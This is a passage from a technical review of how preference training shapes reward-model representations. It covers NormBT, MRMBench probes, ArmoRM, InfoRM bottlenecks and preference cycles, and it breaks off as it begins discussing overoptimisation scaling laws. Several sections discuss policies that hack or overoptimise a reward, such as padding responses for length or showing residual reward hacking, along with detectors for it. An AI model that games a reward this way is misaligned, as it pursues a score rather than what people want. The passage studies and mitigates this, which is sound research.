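These differences allow DPO to widen the representation but don't guarantee that it will. RLVR also acts through token probabilities, yet RankMe fell during RLVR. The narrower model also wrote less varied responses. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that 2,400 steps of RLVR improved the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts but reduced the chance of solving it within 256. The training tasks, the source of the responses and the objective all changed between DPO and RLVR, so the study can't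 separate their effects. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Their analysis of pretraining gives another reason to doubt that preference training must narrow representations. In a simplified model, they found that the later loss of variety occurred only when some classes were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was missing, the representation expanded and then levelled off. A reward model meets neither condition if chosen and rejected responses are treated as its two classes. The parallel is loose, however, because the simplified model learns a separate weight vector for each class, while a reward model has a single reward head.

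Higher rank did not always mean better generalisation either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, another small open model, on the Anthropic-HH preference dataset. Checkpoints with more pretraining had higher RankMe and a lower loss on held-out examples from that dataset, but a higher loss on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm. In Hong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter comparison, by contrast, lower rank on the training data accompanied weaker performance on subtle pairs. The two studies used different measures, texts and kinds of model, so their results don't contradict each other, but a rise or fall in rank alone can't show that a model will generalise badly.

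## Which differences between responses do reward models keep or lose?

We can't tell from a low effective rank which distinctions a reward model has lost. The model might easily separate harmful answers from harmless ones while giving correct and subtly wrong code almost the same hidden state. Pairwise training tends to favour this outcome because the model learns faster from pairs whose hidden states are already far apart.

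### Distant pairs produce larger updates

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse how much each pair changes the model's weights. For the reward head w, the length of the gradient is

σ(−m) · |h⁺ − h⁻|

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong ranking. The second is the representation distance.

Suppose a reward model misranks two pairs, both with a margin of −0.5, but the hidden states are 1 unit apart in one pair and 10 units apart in the other. The prediction error is 0.62 for both, so the gradients with respect to w have lengths of 0.62 and 6.2. The resulting changes in margin differ by a factor of 100, because the distance scales both the gradient and the effect of the change in w on the margin. With a learning rate of 0.01 and fixed hidden states, one update raises the distant pair's margin by 0.62, enough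 to correct the ranking. The close pair would need about 90 updates from its own gradient but gets only one per epoch.

This scaling is normal in logistic regression, and longer training would reduce its effect. Once the model ranked the distant pairs confidently, their prediction errors would shrink and the close pairs would supply more of the gradient. But reward model training usually stops well before that point.

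For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit. They assume that the matrices J⁺ and J⁻, which describe how each hidden state responds to the network's weights, differ by at most L · |h⁺ − h⁻| for some constant L. The gradient's length is then at most

σ(−m) · |w| · L · |h⁺ − h⁻|

Close pairs therefore produce small gradients, but distant pairs may too. The assumption could also fail in a collapsed model, because two very different texts with nearly the same hidden state might still have very different J matrices.

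The relationship seems to hold in practice. Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs with similar margins, the gradient grew with representation distance. In gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, the distance also correlated at 0.93 with the network's full sensitivity to a pair. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation rose from 0.68 at the start of reward training to 0.93 later in training.

### Code that differs by one letter

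Xie and colleagues compared the four main categories of RewardBench: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and produced the smallest gradients. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the texts have little in common. In one reasoning pair, both responses are Go functions for finding the largest prime factor of n. They are identical except that the correct one checks whether the candidate factor j is prime and the wrong one checks n instead.

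A small distance doesn't always mean that a pair is valuable. Two nearly identical answers of equal quality also have similar hidden states, and the preference between them may be arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry loss gives such pairs a weak update, which is useful, but it does the same to pairs like the prime-factor example, where a weak update is harmful.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/|h⁺ − h⁻|, where μ is a running average of the distance. If μ is 5, the two misranked pairs above get weights of 5 and 0.5, and both head gradients have a length of 3.1. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't reduce its loss just by moving hidden states apart. The best margin for each pair stays the same. The weights change only which pairs take priority when the model can't fit them all or training ends too soon.

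They trained reward models from gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 80,000 pairs, taken either from Unified-Feedback, a broad collection of preference datasets, or from Skywork's curated dataset. The table shows how many percentage points RewardBench accuracy changed when NormBT replaced the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

| Starting model and data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
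|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

Reasoning improved in all four settings, by 5.3 points on average, while the average change in each of the other categories was below 0.6 points. Where the plain and NormBT models disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated among pairs whose two responses were close together in the starting model. Xie and colleagues repeated the Gemma comparison with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs. Reasoning improved by 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

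That uncertainty makes the comparisons with other methods harder to interpret, since they appear to come from single runs. For Gemma on Unified-Feedback, the plain loss reached 75.4% on reasoning and NormBT reached 80.7%. Limiting the gradient's overall length reached 78.0%, and weighting each pair by the difference between its human ratings reached 78.1%. Part of NormBT's gain may therefore come from restraining large updates in general. Softening the labels lowered the score to 72.3%. Replacing the distance in NormBT with cosine similarity removed the gain entirely, which fits the theory, because the head's gradient depends on the distance, not the angle.

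The hard chat results have a different cause. The Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback ranked only about 40% of these pairs correctly with either loss, while the one trained on Skywork's data ranked 73% correctly. As on RM-Bench's hard pairs, a score below the 50% expected from guessing suggests that the model tends to score the worse response higher. Larger updates from close pairs don't correct that if the training data reward the wrong feature.

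NormBT also did better at picking the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. But the gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so it may share some of the biases of the models it was used to evaluate.

### What probes recover

A reward model's errors don't show whether its hidden states lack the relevant information, so Huo and colleagues tested for that information with MRMBench, a benchmark built from the six probes introduced earlier. The harmlessness probe uses harm ratings from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other five use ratings from HelpSteer. Each probe trains for one epoch on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses, then classifies about 1,000 new ones. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per property, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

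In the table, "starting model" means Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and "Skywork" means the reward model that Skywork trained from it. "URM" means URM-LLaMA-3-8B, which had the second-highest average on the easy version.

| Property (easy version) | RM-Gemma-2B | Starting model | Skywork | URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
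| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.7% | 77.2% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 81.9% | 82.2% |

The Skywork model beats its starting model on all six properties, so preference training seems to have made them easier to read from the hidden state. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, but they describe the baselines inconsistently, in one place as trained on preference data and in another as not. The comparison supports their conclusion only if the baselines were not trained on preference data.

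A bigger problem with the accuracies is that RM-Gemma-2B and an unrelated 3-billion-parameter reward model score within 0.2 points of each other on every task. The most likely explanation is that both probes give every response the most common label. If so, the first column shows the accuracy a probe can reach while ignoring the hidden state, and the Skywork model beats it only on harmlessness. URM also beats it on helpfulness and correctness, by about three points. The scores for a third model, UltraRM-13B, are almost the same six numbers in a different order, which looks like an error in the table.

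A probe can extract information about a label even if it is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Suppose 71.7% of responses are helpful, and a probe correctly classifies 75% of the helpful ones and 60% of the unhelpful ones. Its accuracy is 70.8%, slightly worse than labelling every response helpful. But the probe does distinguish the two groups, since the average of its accuracies on them is 67.5%, compared with 50% for a probe that always gives the same answer.

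Some of the probes also seem to have trained badly. Several score about 21% on the three-label coherence task, where always predicting the most common label would probably score about 73%. Low scores on this task therefore reflect the probe more than the hidden states.

Reward models most clearly keep information about harmlessness. The Skywork model's probe reaches 89.0% on the easy version and 85.6% on the hard one, 8.6 and 10 points above the starting model. Xie and colleagues also found that safety pairs were among those with distant hidden states, so the probe result fits their account of which differences models learn fastest during training.

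### Do probe scores predict better policies?

Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two Llama models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, then used each to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For every property, the probe's accuracy on the hard version correlated at more than 0.8 with how often a judge preferred the new policy to the original on that property. Overall win rate correlated at 0.89 with the average MRMBench score, 0.78 with RM-Bench and 0.34 with RewardBench.

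These ten reward models differ only in size and amount of data. A larger model with more data would probably have both higher probe scores and a better reward head, so the correlation doesn't show that richer hidden states improve the policy. A stricter test would compare reward models that rank pairs equally well but have different probe scores.

### Nineteen heads on the same hidden state

Interpretable reward models offer another way to examine the hidden state because they compute several scores from it. ArmoRM, the gold standard in Hong and colleagues' experiments, has 19 heads that score different aspects of a response and a small network that weights them according to the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes its training. The developers froze the backbone of a Llama-3 8B reward model already trained with the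 Bradley–Terry loss and fitted the heads by linear regression, so pairwise training shaped the hidden states but not the heads.

An informal, unreviewed audit of ArmoRM compared the scores its heads gave to 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had correlations above 0.7, and the heads formed about five groups. The head labeled safety correlated at 0.86 with honesty, 0.84 with harmlessness and 0.83 with truthfulness. Some of the audit's labels, such as "engagement" and "depth", don't appear in ArmoRM's list of objectives, so some heads may be mislabeled. Mislabeling wouldn't change the number of groups, but the correlations between particular properties need checking.

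The hidden state can keep properties distinct even when their scores are correlated. According to the audit, the heads' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, and overlap between them explains only 28% of the variation in the correlations, so most of that variation must come from how the hidden states vary. For example, two heads can have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, each with a component of 0.3 along the same direction. If the hidden states have a variance of 100 in that direction and 1 in every other, the two scores correlate at 0.90. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared direction but leaves a variance of 2, so another linear layer could still tell the properties apart.

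The properties may also be correlated in the responses themselves, since a safe answer is often an honest one. The audit attributes the overlap to pretraining, but without the same measurements on the original Llama model, we can't tell how much came from pretraining and how much from the pairwise loss.

Pairs that differ mainly in one property give a better test. The audit took such pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset of ratings from 0 to 4, choosing responses that differed by at least 2 in one property and at most 1 in the others. The verbosity head correctly ranked 95% of the 200 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, and the complexity head correctly ranked 86% of the 35 that differed mainly in complexity, although the two heads correlated at 0.77 on HH-RLHF. These results suggest that the hidden states keep length and complexity at least partly separate. A stronger test would also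 check whether the complexity head does worse than the verbosity head on the verbosity pairs.

When ranking 200 pairs by helpfulness, the helpfulness head was correct on 67%, while the heads labelled safety and engagement were correct on 71% and 72%. These differences could be due to chance in a sample of this size. But if the result holds up, the hidden states may separate style more cleanly than helpfulness.

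The audit also found that 50 directions contained about 80% of the variance in ArmoRM's hidden states. A classifier using only those directions predicted whether a head's score was above or below its median with 74% to 92% accuracy, depending on the head. The full hidden state would allow perfect accuracy, because each score is a linear function of it. The lower-variance directions therefore also affect the scores, as Li and colleagues found for question answering.

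### Scoring hidden states or token probabilities

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that explicit reward models, which apply a linear head to hidden states, cope better with new wording than implicit ones. An implicit reward model uses the policy's own probabilities, as DPO does, and its reward is β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. The finding suggests that pairwise training does not remove most of the meaning from hidden states, because a reward model that reads them should then cope badly with new wording.

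A simplified case shows why they generalise differently. Suppose every response is one word, only the last layer trains, and the training pair prefers "True" to "False". In the explicit model, the update changes the reward of any other response z by

η · σ(−m) · h(z) · (h("True") − h("False"))

If "True" and "Correct" both lie at 1 along some direction, and "False" and "Wrong" both lie at −1, then a training step that prefers "True" to "False" also raises the reward of "Correct" by 2ησ(−m) and lowers the reward of "Wrong" by the same amount, even though neither word was in the pair.

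The implicit model has separate output weights for each word. Training on the same pair raises the score of "True" and lowers the score of "False", but doesn't change the weights for "Correct" or "Wrong", so the difference between the rewards of those two words stays the same. When the whole network trains, the hidden states also change, and some learning can spread to other words. Razin and colleagues show that even then, raising the reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

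They tested this with six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds, then measured how accurately each ranked responses in three situations:

- new examples from UltraFeedback
- the same kind of examples with the responses paraphrased or translated into another language
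- examples from different subjects, using two mathematics datasets and one of code.

Explicit models generally did better on the ordinary examples, paraphrases and translations, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. Reading hidden states therefore seems to help with recognising the same meaning in different words, but not with every kind of new data.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct responses without getting much better at writing them. This weakens another possible explanation, that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to do both. The model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). For a margin equal to β, that factor is about 2.7, so if the original model finds a correct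 answer once in a billion attempts, the new one could still find fewer than three.

They also tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Both models started from Pythia-1B. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, although the implicit model never produced a valid route.

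This is evidence against severe representation collapse, since an explicit model can transfer a preference to a translation only if its hidden states reflect what the two texts have in common. But the experiment doesn't measure how much information either kind of reward model lost during training. An explicit model could lose a lot of information and still do better than one that depends on particular words.

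### Missing from the hidden state or unread by the head?

The evidence suggests that reward models' hidden states usually keep information about broad properties of responses, even if the reward head makes little use of it. ArmoRM is the strongest example. It added new heads and a weighting network to a frozen backbone that had already gone through pairwise training, and it ranked 97.3% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly. The hidden states must therefore have kept enough information to separate nearly all of those pairs. The new heads had the advantage of learning from ratings, which provide more information about a response than a preference label does.

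The information also doesn't seem to disappear in the last layer. When Huo and colleagues trained probes at four depths in two reward models, the probes on the last layer performed best. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying how reward models compute their scores, applies the reward head to the hidden states of every layer and records where the difference between the two responses' scores reaches half its final size. In the Skywork model, this happens about 90% of the way through its 32 layers for every property tested. Differences between the responses could exist earlier in directions that don't affect the reward head's output, so this result shows when they line up with w, not when they first appear in the model.

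Information outside the reward may also be useful for training a policy. Huo and colleagues grouped hidden states by the six properties and found the centre of each group. During PPO, they discarded any response whose hidden state was far from every centre, because they considered its reward less reliable. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. These distances depend on every direction of the hidden state, not only on w. The method may only be detecting unusual text, but the reward alone didn't provide that information.

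It is less clear whether reward models keep information about subtle errors. NormBT ranks more of the close pairs correctly with the same architecture and data, so the plain loss fails to teach the model some distinctions it could learn. The plain model's hidden states may not contain these distinctions, or its reward head may not use them.

Researchers could find out by collecting close pairs that the plain model gets wrong and training new linear heads on some of them, one using frozen hidden states from the reward model and one using those from its starting checkpoint. If the head trained on the reward model's states ranked the remaining pairs correctly, those states would contain the information, but the original head would not be using it. If only the head trained on the starting checkpoint's states succeeded, reward training would have removed the information or made it harder to extract.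 If both heads failed, the starting model may never have represented the error in a form that a linear head could use, in which case the pairwise loss did not remove it.

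## Is a narrower representation always worse?

A reward model has to ignore most of what a text contains, and a narrower representation can make its scores more reliable by dropping misleading cues. For example, if raters often pick the longer answer, a model whose representation leaves out length can't reward a policy for padding. Some researchers therefore compress the representation on purpose, but it is hard to remove the misleading cues without losing the useful ones.

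### Keeping only what predicts the preference

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *InfoRM* that reward overoptimisation arises mainly because many rules fit the same preference labels. A reward model may learn a rule that relies on a spurious feature, which correlates with the labels but has nothing to do with what people want. Length is their main example. The rule works on the training data, but a policy can exploit it by producing more of the feature.

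Their remedy is an information bottleneck, a method from information theory for keeping only the part of an input that helps to predict something else. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. InfoRM inserts a compressed vector S between the text X and the reward, and its objective is to

maximise I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y)

where Y is the preference label. The first term grows as S becomes better at predicting the preference. The second measures what S retains about the text beyond the preference itself, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises this.

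Neither term is practical to calculate for text, so the model trains on an approximation. An extra layer turns the hidden state into a mean a and a spread b for each entry of S. The model then draws s = a + b · ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and a small network g converts s into a reward. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + λ · (cost of s⁺ + cost of s⁻)

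The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the distribution of S for that text and a standard normal distribution. An entry of S with mean a and standard deviation b adds ½(a² + b² − 1 − log b²) to the penalty. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, but it is pure noise with no information about the text. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.81.

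The a² terms add up to the squared length of the mean vector. InfoRM therefore deliberately pushes towards a narrow representation, using the kind of penalty that drove the hidden states to two opposite points in the idealised model. Its representations need not end up at two such points, because g isn't linear and real texts share a network.

This loss is also stricter than the objective. Because the model computes S from X alone, I(X; S) equals I(X; S | Y) + I(S; Y). The penalty in the loss is an upper bound on I(X; S), so it penalizes all the information the model keeps, including the information that predicts the preference.

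### Predictive cues can still be spurious

A bottleneck favours cues that help to predict the labels relative to how much information they take up, whether or not they are spurious. The table shows this comparison for three invented cues, assuming that the model must store each cue completely or not at all and that no other cue affects the choice. In this example, half of all responses are long, and one in a thousand contains dangerous instructions. Predictive gain and stored information are both measured in nats, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact contains 0.693 nats of information.

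| Cue | Gain in prediction per pair | Storage cost per pair | Kept if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, if raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time | 0.041 | 1.386 | 0.03 |
| Dangerous instructions, if raters always reject them | 0.0014 | 0.0158 | 0.09 |
| Length, if raters pick the longer answer 95% of the time | 0.247 | 1.386 | 0.18 |

With λ at 0.05, the bottleneck drops the weak length cue and keeps the rare safety cue, as intended. But if length predicts 95% of choices, no value of λ removes the length cue while keeping the safety cue. Compression removes spurious features that are weak predictors or duplicate better ones, but it keeps those that predict the labels well.

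Reward models seem to rely on features that are predictive but brittle. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that reversed their preferences after paraphrasing or other changes that left the meaning intact, and they attribute the reversals to such features.

### Gold scores and judged responses

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This gold model labelled preference pairs for training much smaller proxy reward models, which then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With a standard proxy, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, even after the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels. A KL penalty also helped the standard proxy, but penalties above 0.001 limited the policy's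 final gold score, and InfoRM did better than the standard proxy at every penalty they tried.

In a later experiment, the reward models were trained on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons with the policy trained with a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. Against a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

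Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeating the comparison with four base models, and got more mixed results. The last two columns of the table give InfoRM's wins and losses against a standard reward model with a KL penalty; the rest were ties.

| Base model | RewardBench accuracy, standard → InfoRM | Helpfulness prompts, win / lose | Harmlessness prompts, win / lose |
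|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9% → 68.7% | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% → 72.1% | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9% → 71.2% | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% → 78.5% | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% |

With every base model, InfoRM ranked more RewardBench pairs correctly than the standard reward model did. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, the two models' accuracies were within half a point of each other, except that InfoRM scored 2.4 points higher on harmlessness with Llama3. One would expect this pattern if the bottleneck removed cues that work only on familiar data.

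On harmlessness prompts, however, InfoRM lost more often than it won with two of the four base models. Policies trained with it also got worse on these prompts late in training, which the extension describes as residual reward hacking. Only the standard reward model was used with a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. Still, the results show that the bottleneck alone doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting the reward.

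In the extension, InfoRM policies based on Llama2-7B also wrote much shorter responses than standard ones. This is indirect evidence for the claim that the bottleneck filters out length. Probing the compressed vector for length would show whether the information is gone or is still present but unused by g.

### Outliers as a warning of reward hacking

A compressed representation can also help detect reward hacking. In *InfoRM*, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were overcautious, off-topic or repetitive. In InfoRM's compressed space, most of the flagged responses lay far from those of the SFT model. In a standard reward model's hidden states, outliers were only weakly related to overoptimisation.

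They turned this into a warning signal, the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response, multiplies that distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds up the results. If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 10 form another at a distance of 8, the index is 9 + 80 = 89. When they trained a policy on the standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared, and stayed high. With InfoRM as the reward model, it stayed much lower.

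The extension replaces this index with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the SFT responses vary in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.1 in one direction and 2 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A response 0.5 units from the mean in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, while one 2 units away in the second has a distance of 1. If the SFT responses follow a normal distribution, about 1% of them should lie beyond a known cutoff, so a much larger share of policy responses beyond it is a warning sign. The Mahalanobis distance separated the flagged responses from the others, but ordinary distance and cosine similarity did not. This pattern held for four base models on fifteen datasets.

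This helps explain why a narrower representation can be useful here. When normal responses hardly vary in most directions, a response that departs along one of those directions stands out. But the representation must still encode what makes the response unusual. If a bottleneck removed every trace of repetition, a repetitive response would land among the normal ones. GPT-4 was also used to detect fairly obvious faults, so the results don't show that a fluent but false answer would be an outlier.

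### What disappears from safety reward models

The InfoRM papers rely mostly on the policy's behaviour to infer what the bottleneck removes. Liu and Shukla looked at the representations directly in *Compression at a Cost*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They took reward models trained on safety preferences and fitted sparse autoencoders to the vectors just before and just after the bottleneck.

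A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the vector's entries. *SAFER* (2025) labels such features in a reward model by selecting those that differ most between chosen and rejected responses, then uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety. Researchers can estimate what a bottleneck preserves by comparing the features on either side of it.

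Liu and Shukla repeated this comparison at different compression strengths. The spurious structures disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. On RewardBench, the standard reward models had a higher average score than the best bottlenecked version. Liu and Shukla conclude that compression produces specialised safety models that are worse at modelling general preferences.

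The weakening of safety features is consistent with InfoRM's loss, which penalizes relevant information as well as irrelevant information. The RewardBench result is harder to reconcile with the extension's gains on the same benchmark, but the training data may explain the difference. Cues about correct code help on RewardBench's reasoning pairs but do little to predict preferences in a safety dataset, so a bottleneck would remove them. The extension's reward models were also trained on helpfulness data, where more general cues help predict preferences, so the bottleneck would keep more of them.

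The 100% figure also depends on the autoencoders. A feature missing from the second dictionary may be absent from the compressed vector, or the second autoencoder may have failed to learn it. Training a probe for that feature on each vector would help distinguish these cases.

### When finer distinctions expose disagreement

Compression might have a second advantage, unrelated to spurious features. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart separate the embedding loss described earlier from an agreement cost. Embedding loss comes from merging distinguishable responses, while agreement cost arises when no single score per response can reproduce people's combined preferences.

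The simplest case is a preference cycle. Suppose three raters rank three responses as A, B, C, as B, C, A and as C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match the first preference, r(A) − r(B) should be log 2, or about 0.69, and the other two margins should be the same. These three margins would add up to 2.08. But any set of rewards gives

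(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The margins sum to zero, and the loss on each pair is the same convex function of its margin, so the total loss is lowest when every margin is zero. The best reward model therefore gives all three responses the same reward. It predicts a 50% preference for each pair and has a loss of 0.693 per pair, while a model that could predict 2/3 for every pair would have a loss of 0.637.

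In this example, compression changes how we describe the gap but not its size, which is 0.057 per pair. All of it counts as agreement cost if the representation distinguishes the three responses, and as embedding loss if it merges them. Merging only A and C is enough to hide the cycle, because B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, which averages to an even split.

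### Do richer representations raise the loss?

Dong, Yu and Poupart prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P

Here e is the average squared difference between people's true preference probabilities and those that remain after merging. P is the weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every preference is at least ½ + δ, with less weight for cycles that include a very one-sided preference, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The result rests on these assumptions:

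- Each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores for the responses, and the combined preference is the average over raters.
- The reward's margin for a pair is no more extreme than the preference that the representation implies for that pair.
- For comparisons between representations, a richer one keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes.

As the representation becomes richer, e never rises and a lower bound on P never falls. This suggests that an intermediate representation could be best. However, the bound is weak because it subtracts 3e/δ². With δ = 0.1, it is uninformative unless the representation already gives the preference probabilities to within about 3 percentage points.

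The bound also doesn't show which representation is better. The paper draws the two responses in each pair independently, so a third of the pairs in the cycle example compare a response with itself. Averaged over all pairs, the excess loss is 0.038 whether or not the representation merges the responses, but the bound is 0.037 with merging and at most 0.012 without it.

A richer representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss if the network that computes the reward is flexible enough, because the network can give equal rewards to responses that the coarser representation would have merged. A richer representation can still appear to do worse because of the limit on margins. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and people split evenly between A and C. Under the limit, A and C must have equal rewards, and the lowest average loss is 0.693, reached by giving all three the same reward.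 Merging A and B gives a loss of 0.680, which makes compression look helpful. But if the representation keeps all three apart and the margins are free, the loss is 0.675.

The experiments used synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. For the real datasets, they took representations from two pretrained sentence encoders and varied the dimension. As the dimension grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. In the synthetic experiment, each larger representation kept all the distinctions of the smaller ones, so the sum could not have risen if the reward had been unrestricted and perfectly fitted. Any increase there must come from a source such as imperfect fitting or sampling error.

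Limited data is a valid reason to compress a representation, since a model that makes fewer distinctions has fewer scores to estimate. The split into two kinds of loss is exact, and it is useful because a reward model that fits cyclic preferences badly may have lost no information. But the experiments did not fine-tune a language model on preferences, so they don't show that real reward models make too many distinctions.

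### Training the reward and the responses together

Training may not find the right amount of compression by itself. Dong, Yu and Poupart study a procedure that alternates between fitting the representation and the reward to the current responses and reweighting those responses. The reweighting step multiplies each response's probability by exp(c · r), where r is the reward and c is a positive constant, then rescales the probabilities. They show that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next.

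The procedure stops changing the response probabilities only when all the remaining responses to each prompt have the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. Suppose two responses start with equal probability and keep rewards of 1 and 0, with c = 1. The better response's probability rises to 73% after one round and 88% after two. It keeps rising unless the rewards become equal or the other response's probability reaches zero.

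This result doesn't apply to a reward model trained once on a fixed set of pairs. It also leaves out the KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, which would stop the probabilities from drifting indefinitely. But the reason the embedding error can grow also matters for ordinary RLHF. When the reward favours responses whose preferences the representation captures badly, those responses become more common and the error rises.

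### Useful compression or harmful collapse?

Losing a feature is harmful if it affects which of the policy's own responses people prefer. The training pairs alone aren't enough to determine this. If they contain no invented references, for example, a bottleneck can discard the feature that detects them without losing accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. If it does, and the policy later starts inventing references, the reward model can't learn to penalise them from its compressed vector, even with new labels. An uncompressed model might not penalise them at first either, but a new reward head could learn to do so if the hidden state still contained the feature.

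Removing information about length from a reward model's representation may lower accuracy on the original pairs, where longer answers often contain more detail, but improve the ranking of a policy's responses once the policy has learned to pad them. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes that people usually prefer detailed answers, which take more words. A method that removes all information about length could therefore remove some information about detail.

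Several methods target particular features instead of compressing everything. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first tries to identify the variables behind genuine preferences, then trains the reward only on those. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its rewards for mathematical answers hardly changed with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups), while ordinary reward models strongly favoured shorter answers. But that comparison averages over different prompts, and harder problems may need longer solutions. Reward differences between prompts cancel out of the pairwise loss, and a policy can exploit length only if it affects the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

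The test proposed earlier for close pairs, which trains new reward heads, would also work here. One head would train on the vectors from before the bottleneck and the other on those from after it, both using newly labelled pairs that the policy generated at different stages of training. If the first head ranked other pairs from the policy better, compression had removed useful information. If the second did as well or better, the lost information was unnecessary for ranking those responses, however low the effective rank.

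## How could narrow representations lead to reward overoptimisation?

A narrow representation could contribute to overoptimisation by giving good responses the same hidden state as responses that score highly without being good. The policy could then raise its score without improving its responses. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the reward depends on only one direction of the hidden state, and variation in the other directions doesn't affect it.

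### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

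They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. In both cases d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of 2.4. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

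best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

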